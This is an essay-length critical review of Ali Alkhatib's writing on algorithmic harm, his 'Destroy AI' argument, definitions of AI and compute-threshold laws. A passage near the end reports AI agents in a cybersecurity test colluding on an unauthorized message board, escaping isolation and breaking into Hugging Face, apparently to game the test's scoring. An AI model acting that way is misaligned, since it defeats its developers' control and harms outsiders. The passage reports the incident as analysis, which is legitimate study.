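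Alkhatib's line that AIs "exhort us to live in their utopia" draws attention away from the people whose choices the theory is about. It treats software as the actor, when a bank or a court decides to use a model and to treat its output as final. Alkhatib knows this. Elsewhere in the paper he asks designers to reckon with their part in giving these systems power, and in the January post he admits that he feels clumsy talking about what an algorithm "understands".

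### Eight dollars and a quarter of a million

In the same post, Alkhatib imagines using a model to explain why someone has $8 to their name when their neighbors have $250,000. The model might attribute the difference to ZIP code. He writes that the direct answer is "because their ancestors were slaves", and that a computational model can't grasp this.

He gives no source for the figures, but they almost certainly come from *The Color of Wealth in Boston*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published with researchers at Duke University and The New School in 2015. It estimated the median net worth in the Boston area at $247,500 for white households and $8 for American Black households, which it counted separately from Caribbean ones. The larger number is therefore rounded up, and both are medians for groups across a metropolitan area, not the savings of neighbors. Net worth also subtracts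 debts, so a household with a net worth of $8 might own a car and owe nearly its full value. The survey was fairly small, so the enormous gap is much more certain than the exact figure of $8.

The study's estimate for Caribbean Black households was $12,000, although many of those families also descend from enslaved people. Slavery is essential to the explanation, but so are later events such as housing discrimination and migration. Alkhatib's direct answer is therefore also an abridged map, though a far better one than a ZIP code. Researchers found the gap by collecting data, including details of ancestry that a lender's records would probably lack.

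The example does show that a model can predict well without representing a cause. Suppose a lender trains a model on addresses and savings. It may correctly predict that people in a poor neighborhood are more likely to miss payments, and the lender may refuse them loans or charge them more, which keeps them poor. Alkhatib usually describes harmful systems as detached from reality, but this one would fit reality closely and help preserve it. I'd call that injustice rather than absurdity. Better feedback would correct a false prediction but could leave a true one in place, so the two problems need different remedies.

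### Every administration has to simplify

No government could function if it had to know each citizen as a neighbor does. Scott agreed, writing that administrative systems can represent a community only through "a heroic and greatly schematized process of abstraction and simplification", a passage the critic Horning quotes in *The slovenly wilderness*. A health service, for example, needs lists of people before it can vaccinate them. If abridged maps were harmful in themselves, then under the theory, vaccination would be harmful, along with scientific forestry.

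Scott avoided this conclusion by arguing that the worst disasters needed four things together: a simplified ordering of society, great confidence in planning, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. VentureBeat lists several of these as harms AI might cause. In Scott's book they are mainly conditions for disaster, and simplification without the other three is an ordinary part of government.

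Alkhatib makes a similar allowance using his own step counts. They once showed two weeks without running because he had just moved and had to quarantine during the pandemic. He knew this and could disregard the gap, but an insurer with the same data might have concluded that he was lazy. The data are equally simplified in both cases. The difference is whether anyone who knows the missing facts can affect the decision.

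This answers the objection, but it makes the theory less distinctive, because a paper form that nobody can dispute would be as dangerous as a neural network, and a model with a good appeals process might be safer than either. The theory also offers little guidance on how much simplification is acceptable when the alternative is an official's discretion.

The sociologist Fourcade raises a different difficulty in *Learning Like a State*. States once had to flatten society into a few categories before they could read it, but machine learning can find its categories in the data, so flattening is "no longer necessary". On this view, a modern model is nothing like a grid of spruce. I think this weakens the forest comparison more than the argument it illustrates, because someone still chooses which data to gather and which outcome to predict. People may also find it harder to dispute a category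 that a model found, since it may not have a name.

### Who can afford to leave

A company also differs from a state in that its customers can go elsewhere. By Alkhatib's reasoning, an institution that people can freely leave should correct its mistakes, so the theory would not apply to most businesses.

His January post contains a reply, though he wrote it as a list of ideas that hadn't fit into the paper. The same rule can affect two people very differently. A parking ticket could ruin one person, while hundreds would mean nothing to Jeff Bezos. Twitter had just suspended Donald Trump, and Alkhatib thought that even a permanent ban would disrupt Trump's life less than a temporary one would disrupt the life of a Black woman who relied on the site for her career. He predicted that Trump would be fine. Trump launched his own social network in 2022 and won the presidency again in 2024.

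His gravest example is sex workers, who had used online forums to warn each other about dangerous clients. In 2018, an American law known as FOSTA-SESTA made websites liable for promoting prostitution, and many closed those forums. Alkhatib writes that sex workers have died since. He calls it "sadistic" to apply rules evenly without considering how they will affect each person's life.

Powerful users can also bargain with platforms. In 2019 Apple learned that Facebook had been paying people, including teenagers, to install an app that monitored their phones. Apple withdrew Facebook's permission to run internal apps but restored it within days. Alkhatib doubts that the independent developer of a popular podcast app would have got the same treatment. He has also heard rumors that YouTube's biggest stars have contacts inside the company who can restore their advertising, while everyone else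 uses the automated appeals process. He offers these as questions for research.

Graeber's discussion of games connects the examples. Players accept a game's made-up rules because they can stop whenever they like. A platform's rules are like that for someone with money or an audience elsewhere, but suspension is "a serious threat" to someone whose income depends on the platform, and to that person the company can be something like a state.

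This reply gives the theory a more useful test than whether an institution is public or private. Investigators could ask what a person would lose by leaving, and whether the person is a customer at all. A rental applicant rejected because of an error in a screening company's report never chose that company, and the landlord who did may never learn of the error. But a film service that recommends bad films will lose subscribers, and Alkhatib's theory explains little about it.

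The comparison with states has limits. Graeber traced bureaucratic power to the threat of force, but platforms can't jail their users. Their power comes from people's dependence on them, which a competitor or a new law can reduce. People also adapt to platforms, and Alkhatib mentions musicians in Chicago's drill scene who learned which titles and collaborations YouTube promotes. Horning expects people to develop similar local knowledge around AI systems, which will make the systems appear to work while most of the burden falls on the people they misread.

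### Refusal and accountability

In 2019 Alkhatib had wanted appeals and audits. In the 2021 paper he goes further, and VentureBeat reports that he suggests undermining oppressive technologies and refusing to take part in unjust systems. He also borrows a question from the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri, who would ask whether a system shifts power before asking whether it meets some numerical definition of fairness. The question is useful because a model can make errors equally often for every group and still leave all of them without an appeal. But it gives no way to judge how much of a shift is too much, or how to weigh it against a benefit such as faster medical treatment.

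Refusal is also hard to reconcile with the January post. If the people a system hurts most are those least able to leave it, they can hardly deprive it of power by leaving. The advice makes more sense for engineers who can decline to build a system or agencies that can decline to buy it.

When Offscreen interviewed him as interim director, he said his public role was to bring the people most affected by technology into the argument about it. He also warned that companies were deploying algorithms so fast that they were eroding the institutions that hold societies together. This worry is surprising because his theory treats powerful institutions as the danger, but he may have meant the institutions through which people can object. He urged the public to assert its right to demand more accountability from the technology giants, but had not yet called for destroying their systems.

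## Independent writing and the case for refusing AI, since 2022

After San Francisco, Alkhatib worked for *Logic(s)*, a technology magazine with Black, Asian and queer perspectives that had partnered with Incite, an institute at Columbia University. Incite's *Logic(s) grows its team* (2024) lists him as the magazine's data science fellow in March 2024. He was its data editor by the time Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry, advertised an interview with him in *Patreon Preview*. Incite's *Logic(s) Magazine* lists the partnership as completed in 2025, and it is unclear whether he still works for the magazine.

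Since October 2025 he has run the AI Skeptics Reading Group, which began with *The AI Con, Week 1* (AI Skeptics Reading Group, 2025). Members read about twenty pages a week from books critical of AI and discuss them by video on Thursdays. The group grew out of a local campaign in southeast Michigan, where the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which develops nuclear weapons, plan to build a computing center. In February 2026 Alkhatib assigned his own "To Live in Their Utopia" and wrote that his recorded talk on it was not his greatest work, "but then again somewhat embarrassingly it kind of is" (*Resisting AI, week 4*, Alkhatib, 2026). Two months later he gave the keynote, "The Uncanny Pessimism of Techno-Optimism", at *The Humanities and Untested Technologies* (Wayne State University Humanities Center, 2026).

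### The argument of "Destroy AI"

In 2019 Alkhatib wrote that he did not want to exclude AI from society. On 24 June 2024, in *Destroy AI*, Alkhatib (2024) announced that he wanted to make the moral case for "sabotaging, circumventing, and destroying" unfair systems as valid responses to harm, and that he was moving away from measuring and fixing them or trying to make them more transparent or accountable. This position abandons most of what he and Bernstein had recommended, including audits and appeals.

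Alkhatib's short essay starts from the worst cases, systems that separate families, bomb neighborhoods, force people out of their homes or deny them medical care. He believes these systems exist to facilitate violence, so a designer who improves one contributes to that violence. He writes that nobody can make the administration of apartheid humane for the people under it. The argument is strong where the purpose itself is wrong, because software that chose families for separation would still separate them even if its error rates were equal for every ethnic group.

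His argument is weaker for some of his other examples. An insurer has to decide which treatments to pay for, and if it scraps its software, somebody will still turn down claims. The fault may be a bad rule or the lack of an appeal, both of which the insurer could fix. Alkhatib also has large language models in mind, but he doesn't show that chatbots exist to facilitate violence, so he needs a separate argument for them.

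He is just as critical of his own field, human-computer interaction, which he writes has reached "a state of abject failure". He argues that CHI and FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, had not responded meaningfully to the deskilling of creative workers or to the environmental and humanitarian damage he attributes to AI. He cites no papers, and researchers in the field had studied some of these subjects. Saxena and Guha, for instance, had spent two years documenting what algorithms did to caseworkers. But Alkhatib's complaint is about whether such research can stop harmful systems, which can keep running while conferences publish careful accounts of them.

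His earlier projects help explain the change. Neither of Dynamo's campaigns could make requesters pay more, and the remedies in *Street-Level Algorithms* depended on companies choosing to adopt them. In "Destroy AI" he demands that systems make "a compelling affirmative case for their existence" or be destroyed, and he insists that the threat be credible. He wants the people a system affects to have some leverage even when its owner won't negotiate.

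He compares this with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the 1810s. They generally chose their targets, often employers who used machines to cut wages or make shoddy cloth. The comparison therefore supports selective resistance better than an attack on a whole technology. Their example is also discouraging as strategy, since Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime and mechanization continued.

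The essay groups together acts that most people would judge differently. Alkhatib praises Glaze, a University of Chicago project that helps artists keep image generators from imitating their style. Someone who wrecks a hospital's software needs a much better justification than an artist who uses Glaze to protect her own work, because that person is making a decision for every patient who relies on the software. The description of Tech Won't Save Us' *Maybe We Should Destroy AI* is more cautious and concerns why destruction "sometimes" makes sense for people whom a system is harming.

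### Reform, and who gets to decide

The month after "Destroy AI", the security expert Bruce Schneier announced a book on AI in government. In *Upcoming Book on AI and Democracy*, Schneier (2024) wrote that he and his co-author wanted to work out how to use the good parts of AI while avoiding the bad ones. A reformer of this kind can point out that people often learn a system is treating them unfairly only because somebody audited it. If researchers stopped measuring these systems, opponents would have less evidence for getting rid of them.

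Reformers can also accept Alkhatib's demand for an affirmative case without accepting sabotage. Drug companies have to show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. A legislature could require the same of companies that make software used to decide who gets a loan or goes to jail. Alkhatib would probably answer that legislatures have mostly declined to do so, which is true, and that people are being harmed in the meantime.

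Neither answer settles who judges whether a system's use is justified. If any injured person may decide, one person can take away something that thousands need. A majority vote would avoid that, but the people models misread are usually a minority. Alkhatib's theory of absurdity suggests a partial answer, which is to give most weight to those who can't leave the system. In Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI Disconnected from Reality?*, he said that being able to pull away from a system when it goes wrong is the "fundamental bedrock" of a productive relationship with it.

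The Michigan campaign is a real dispute of this sort. On its project page, the University of Michigan promises research with tangible benefits for the state's residents. But Ypsilanti Township's *Data Center Information* records that the township board voted in March 2026 to declare strong opposition, and that the local utility authority imposed a 12-month moratorium on water and sewer services for data centers in April. The university is, however, exempt from permitting and zoning laws. In AI Skeptics Reading Group's *summer catch-up* (2026), Alkhatib likened this exemption to a skeleton key. The university told the township supervisor by text message that it had bought another 124 acres.

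In September the university held a town hall to begin a dialogue. According to Michigan Public's *UM town hall panel faces angry, jeering crowd* (2026), residents cursed and interrupted officials trying to explain why the center was needed. The university was offering something like an affirmative case, but the crowd had already rejected it. Both sides could claim to speak for the public, since the residents would live beside the center and the people who might benefit from its research live all over the country. But the residents had no vote that bound the university. They have resisted through public meetings and a utility board, and it isn't obvious that sabotage would serve them better.

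Losing a system can also harm people with few alternatives. Companies market generative AI to disabled people for getting through draining tasks such as outlines and timetables. Puglisi and Boutin-Cooper (2026), in *Disability, Technoethics, and Power*, take those benefits seriously while exploring refusal, and object that companies have pushed the technology out with little civic input. People who rely on such a tool have as good a claim to be heard as people harmed by another tool. In "Destroy AI", Alkhatib asks designers whether they would follow systems or people if the two came into conflict, but he gives no advice for conflicts with people on both sides.

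### Defining AI by what it does to authority

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "AI" itself, which Alkhatib discussed in "Defining AI", an essay circulating by December 2024. He was responding to the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) offers three rough criteria for what counts as AI: whether the task would take a person training or creative effort, whether the system's behavior emerged from data or was specified directly by a developer, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and flexibility.

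Under the second criterion, a formula for setting insurance premiums might count as AI if a computer derived it from past claims, but not if an expert wrote the same formula. Alkhatib thinks this misses what matters, because the customer gets the same bill and has the same trouble disputing it. In a line that A Working Library quotes, he instead defines AI as "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and toward centralized power. The linguist Emily Bender has since taken a similar view, calling AI an ideology in Gulan Media's *Emily M. Bender* (2026).

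Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reason to care where a formula came from, though. Its origin affects how an investigator has to look for a fault, even if it makes no difference to the bill. An expert can explain why she charged more for a certain ZIP code, but a formula learned from claims may contain a prejudice that nobody chose.

Facial recognition, another of Alkhatib's examples, suits his approach better. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face and a police camera that searches a crowd may use much the same technique, so a definition that mentions only the technique can't separate them. The phone gives its owner control over her own device, while the camera lets an officer identify strangers who never agreed to it.

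But Alkhatib's definition is too broad. It covers the tax register that recognized one owner per field, which moved authority from villagers to the state, and Taylor's stopwatches, which moved it from workers to managers. Neither was AI in any ordinary sense. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a more useful borderline case. It averaged people's annual income over the year and used the results, which were often wrong, to demand that they repay welfare benefits. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Alkhatib's definition includes Robodebt, which a definition limited to machine learning would leave out, but it also makes "AI" another name for a kind of bureaucracy.

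The definition is also too narrow. A patient might run a language model on her own computer to write an appeal against her insurer. Using the model shifts a little authority to her, so under the definition it is either not AI or part of a project that her use of it works against. Alkhatib could reply that the model's makers still gain power from her use of it. That may be true of a subscription service, but it is harder to defend for software she can run without them.

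Applying the definition to "Destroy AI" creates a further problem. If AI is by definition a project of disempowerment, then nobody could make a compelling case for any AI's existence, and demanding one is a formality. Alkhatib doesn't seem to want that result. He told Analytics India Magazine that he likes having algorithmic systems organize things in his life and doesn't reject all technology.

The usual alternative definitions of AI also have problems. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) analyzed one hundred official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a sundial, and another third did not define AI at all. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns, 2026), an entry in an anthropology encyclopedia, defines it as machines' simulation of human intelligence, which allows them to do tasks that typically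 require human cognition. That works for most conversations, but it leaves unclear whether a pocket calculator qualifies. Alkhatib's sentence is probably best treated as a way to ask who will lose the power to decide once an institution installs a system, whether that system is a neural network or an insurance formula.

### The training threshold

Alkhatib used his definition to criticize laws that single out AI models by the computing power used to train them. The usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had made prominent. Alkhatib considers it arbitrary because people already do enormous harm with systems far below it. For example, an insurance formula might ruin somebody while using a billionth of a billionth of that computation.

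The reply is that the threshold has a narrower purpose, which is to filter out small developers and spare them the paperwork. Lawmakers worry that the most capable models could help someone build a weapon or could escape their developers' control. They can't easily measure those dangers before a model exists, but developers know roughly how much computation they are about to use, and very few reach 10^26.

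California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use it. As The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York will give large developers 72 hours to report. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither law helps a person whom software wrongly refused a loan.

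Other laws cover some of those harms without using a computation threshold. Another California law bars health insurers from letting AI deny care on medical grounds without a clinician's decision, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These laws apply based on what the software is used for, as Alkhatib would want. His objection therefore counts against claims that the frontier laws regulate AI in general, but it doesn't show that they fail at their own purpose. A more serious problem with their threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold.

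### Worse work for less money

In the same interview with Analytics India Magazine, Alkhatib predicted that managers would use generative AI to push "human-like work of worse quality, more quickly, for less money". The page is undated, but it refers to Sam Altman's statement, made the previous week, that OpenAI produced 100 billion words a day, which dates it to February 2024.

The part about quality has aged badly as a general claim. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, which is still less than half but double the 23% in March. Alkhatib had also quoted Bender's question of why anyone should bother to read what nobody could be bothered to write. One reason is that the text may solve an open problem. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis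 conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, and Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

AI still makes some work worse. West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which advice from AI cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9% while raising their confidence from 30% to 76%. A manager who judged those workers by their confidence would have thought the tool was helping. Alkhatib's forecast seems most accurate where nobody checks the output carefully and least accurate for code and proofs, which a computer can check.

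Evidence of job losses from AI is modest so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month in a very large economy, and some companies may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman sees AI hurting employment in graphic design, marketing and customer service, which fits Alkhatib's concern about creative workers.

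Alkhatib also predicted that managers could always threaten to replace people. A count of layoffs would miss the effect of that threat on a designer who accepts lower pay to keep her job. The threat also becomes more convincing as the models improve. In a speech that Willison (2025) quotes, the writer Cory Doctorow says the industry promises investors that AI can do a worker's job, and that the boss and the AI company will split the salary saved. His account of who gains does not depend on AI doing the work badly, and Alkhatib's would be stronger if it relied less on the machines' incompetence.

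### "Probabilities of doom" and the Hugging Face break-in

"Destroy AI" also accuses CHI and FAccT of letting in "grifters and con artists making up 'probabilities of doom'". These probabilities are personal estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable. Alkhatib is right that nobody can calculate such a number from past cases, because there are none, and the estimates vary enormously. But a made-up number can be an honest attempt to express a judgment, and many of the people who offer one have no product to sell. His complaint also takes in the danger itself, which could be real even if the estimates are worthless.

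In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored, more than to get the answer keys. Gwern (2026), in *July 2026 News*, instead summarized the episode as a model hacking its way out to steal the answers.

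This is good evidence that AI systems can escape confinement, coordinate and damage an outsider against their developer's wishes. Researchers who worry about catastrophe had predicted this general kind of behavior, and after July it was no longer reasonable to treat the whole subject as an invention. But the incident doesn't support any particular probability of extinction. The agents were taking a hacking test and were apparently trying to improve their score. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power or harm people, and a single episode can't show how much worse a future one would be.

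It also bears on Alkhatib's more recent remarks about "values alignment", the effort to make AI act on human values. In AI Skeptics Reading Group's *Disabling Intelligences, reflections* (2026), he picked out a passage by the researcher Rua Williams, who argues that as long as society treats some people as "other", alignment will only legitimize their suffering. Williams's argument raises a fair question about whose values a company builds in. But the agents at Hugging Face had slipped out of OpenAI's control too, and weren't following its values at the expense of somebody else's. That possibility is hard to describe if AI is by definition a project for centralizing power.

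Alkhatib could still cite part of the incident in support of his view. A company ran a dangerous experiment behind inadequate barriers and harmed an organization that had no say in it. California took roughly this position when it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.
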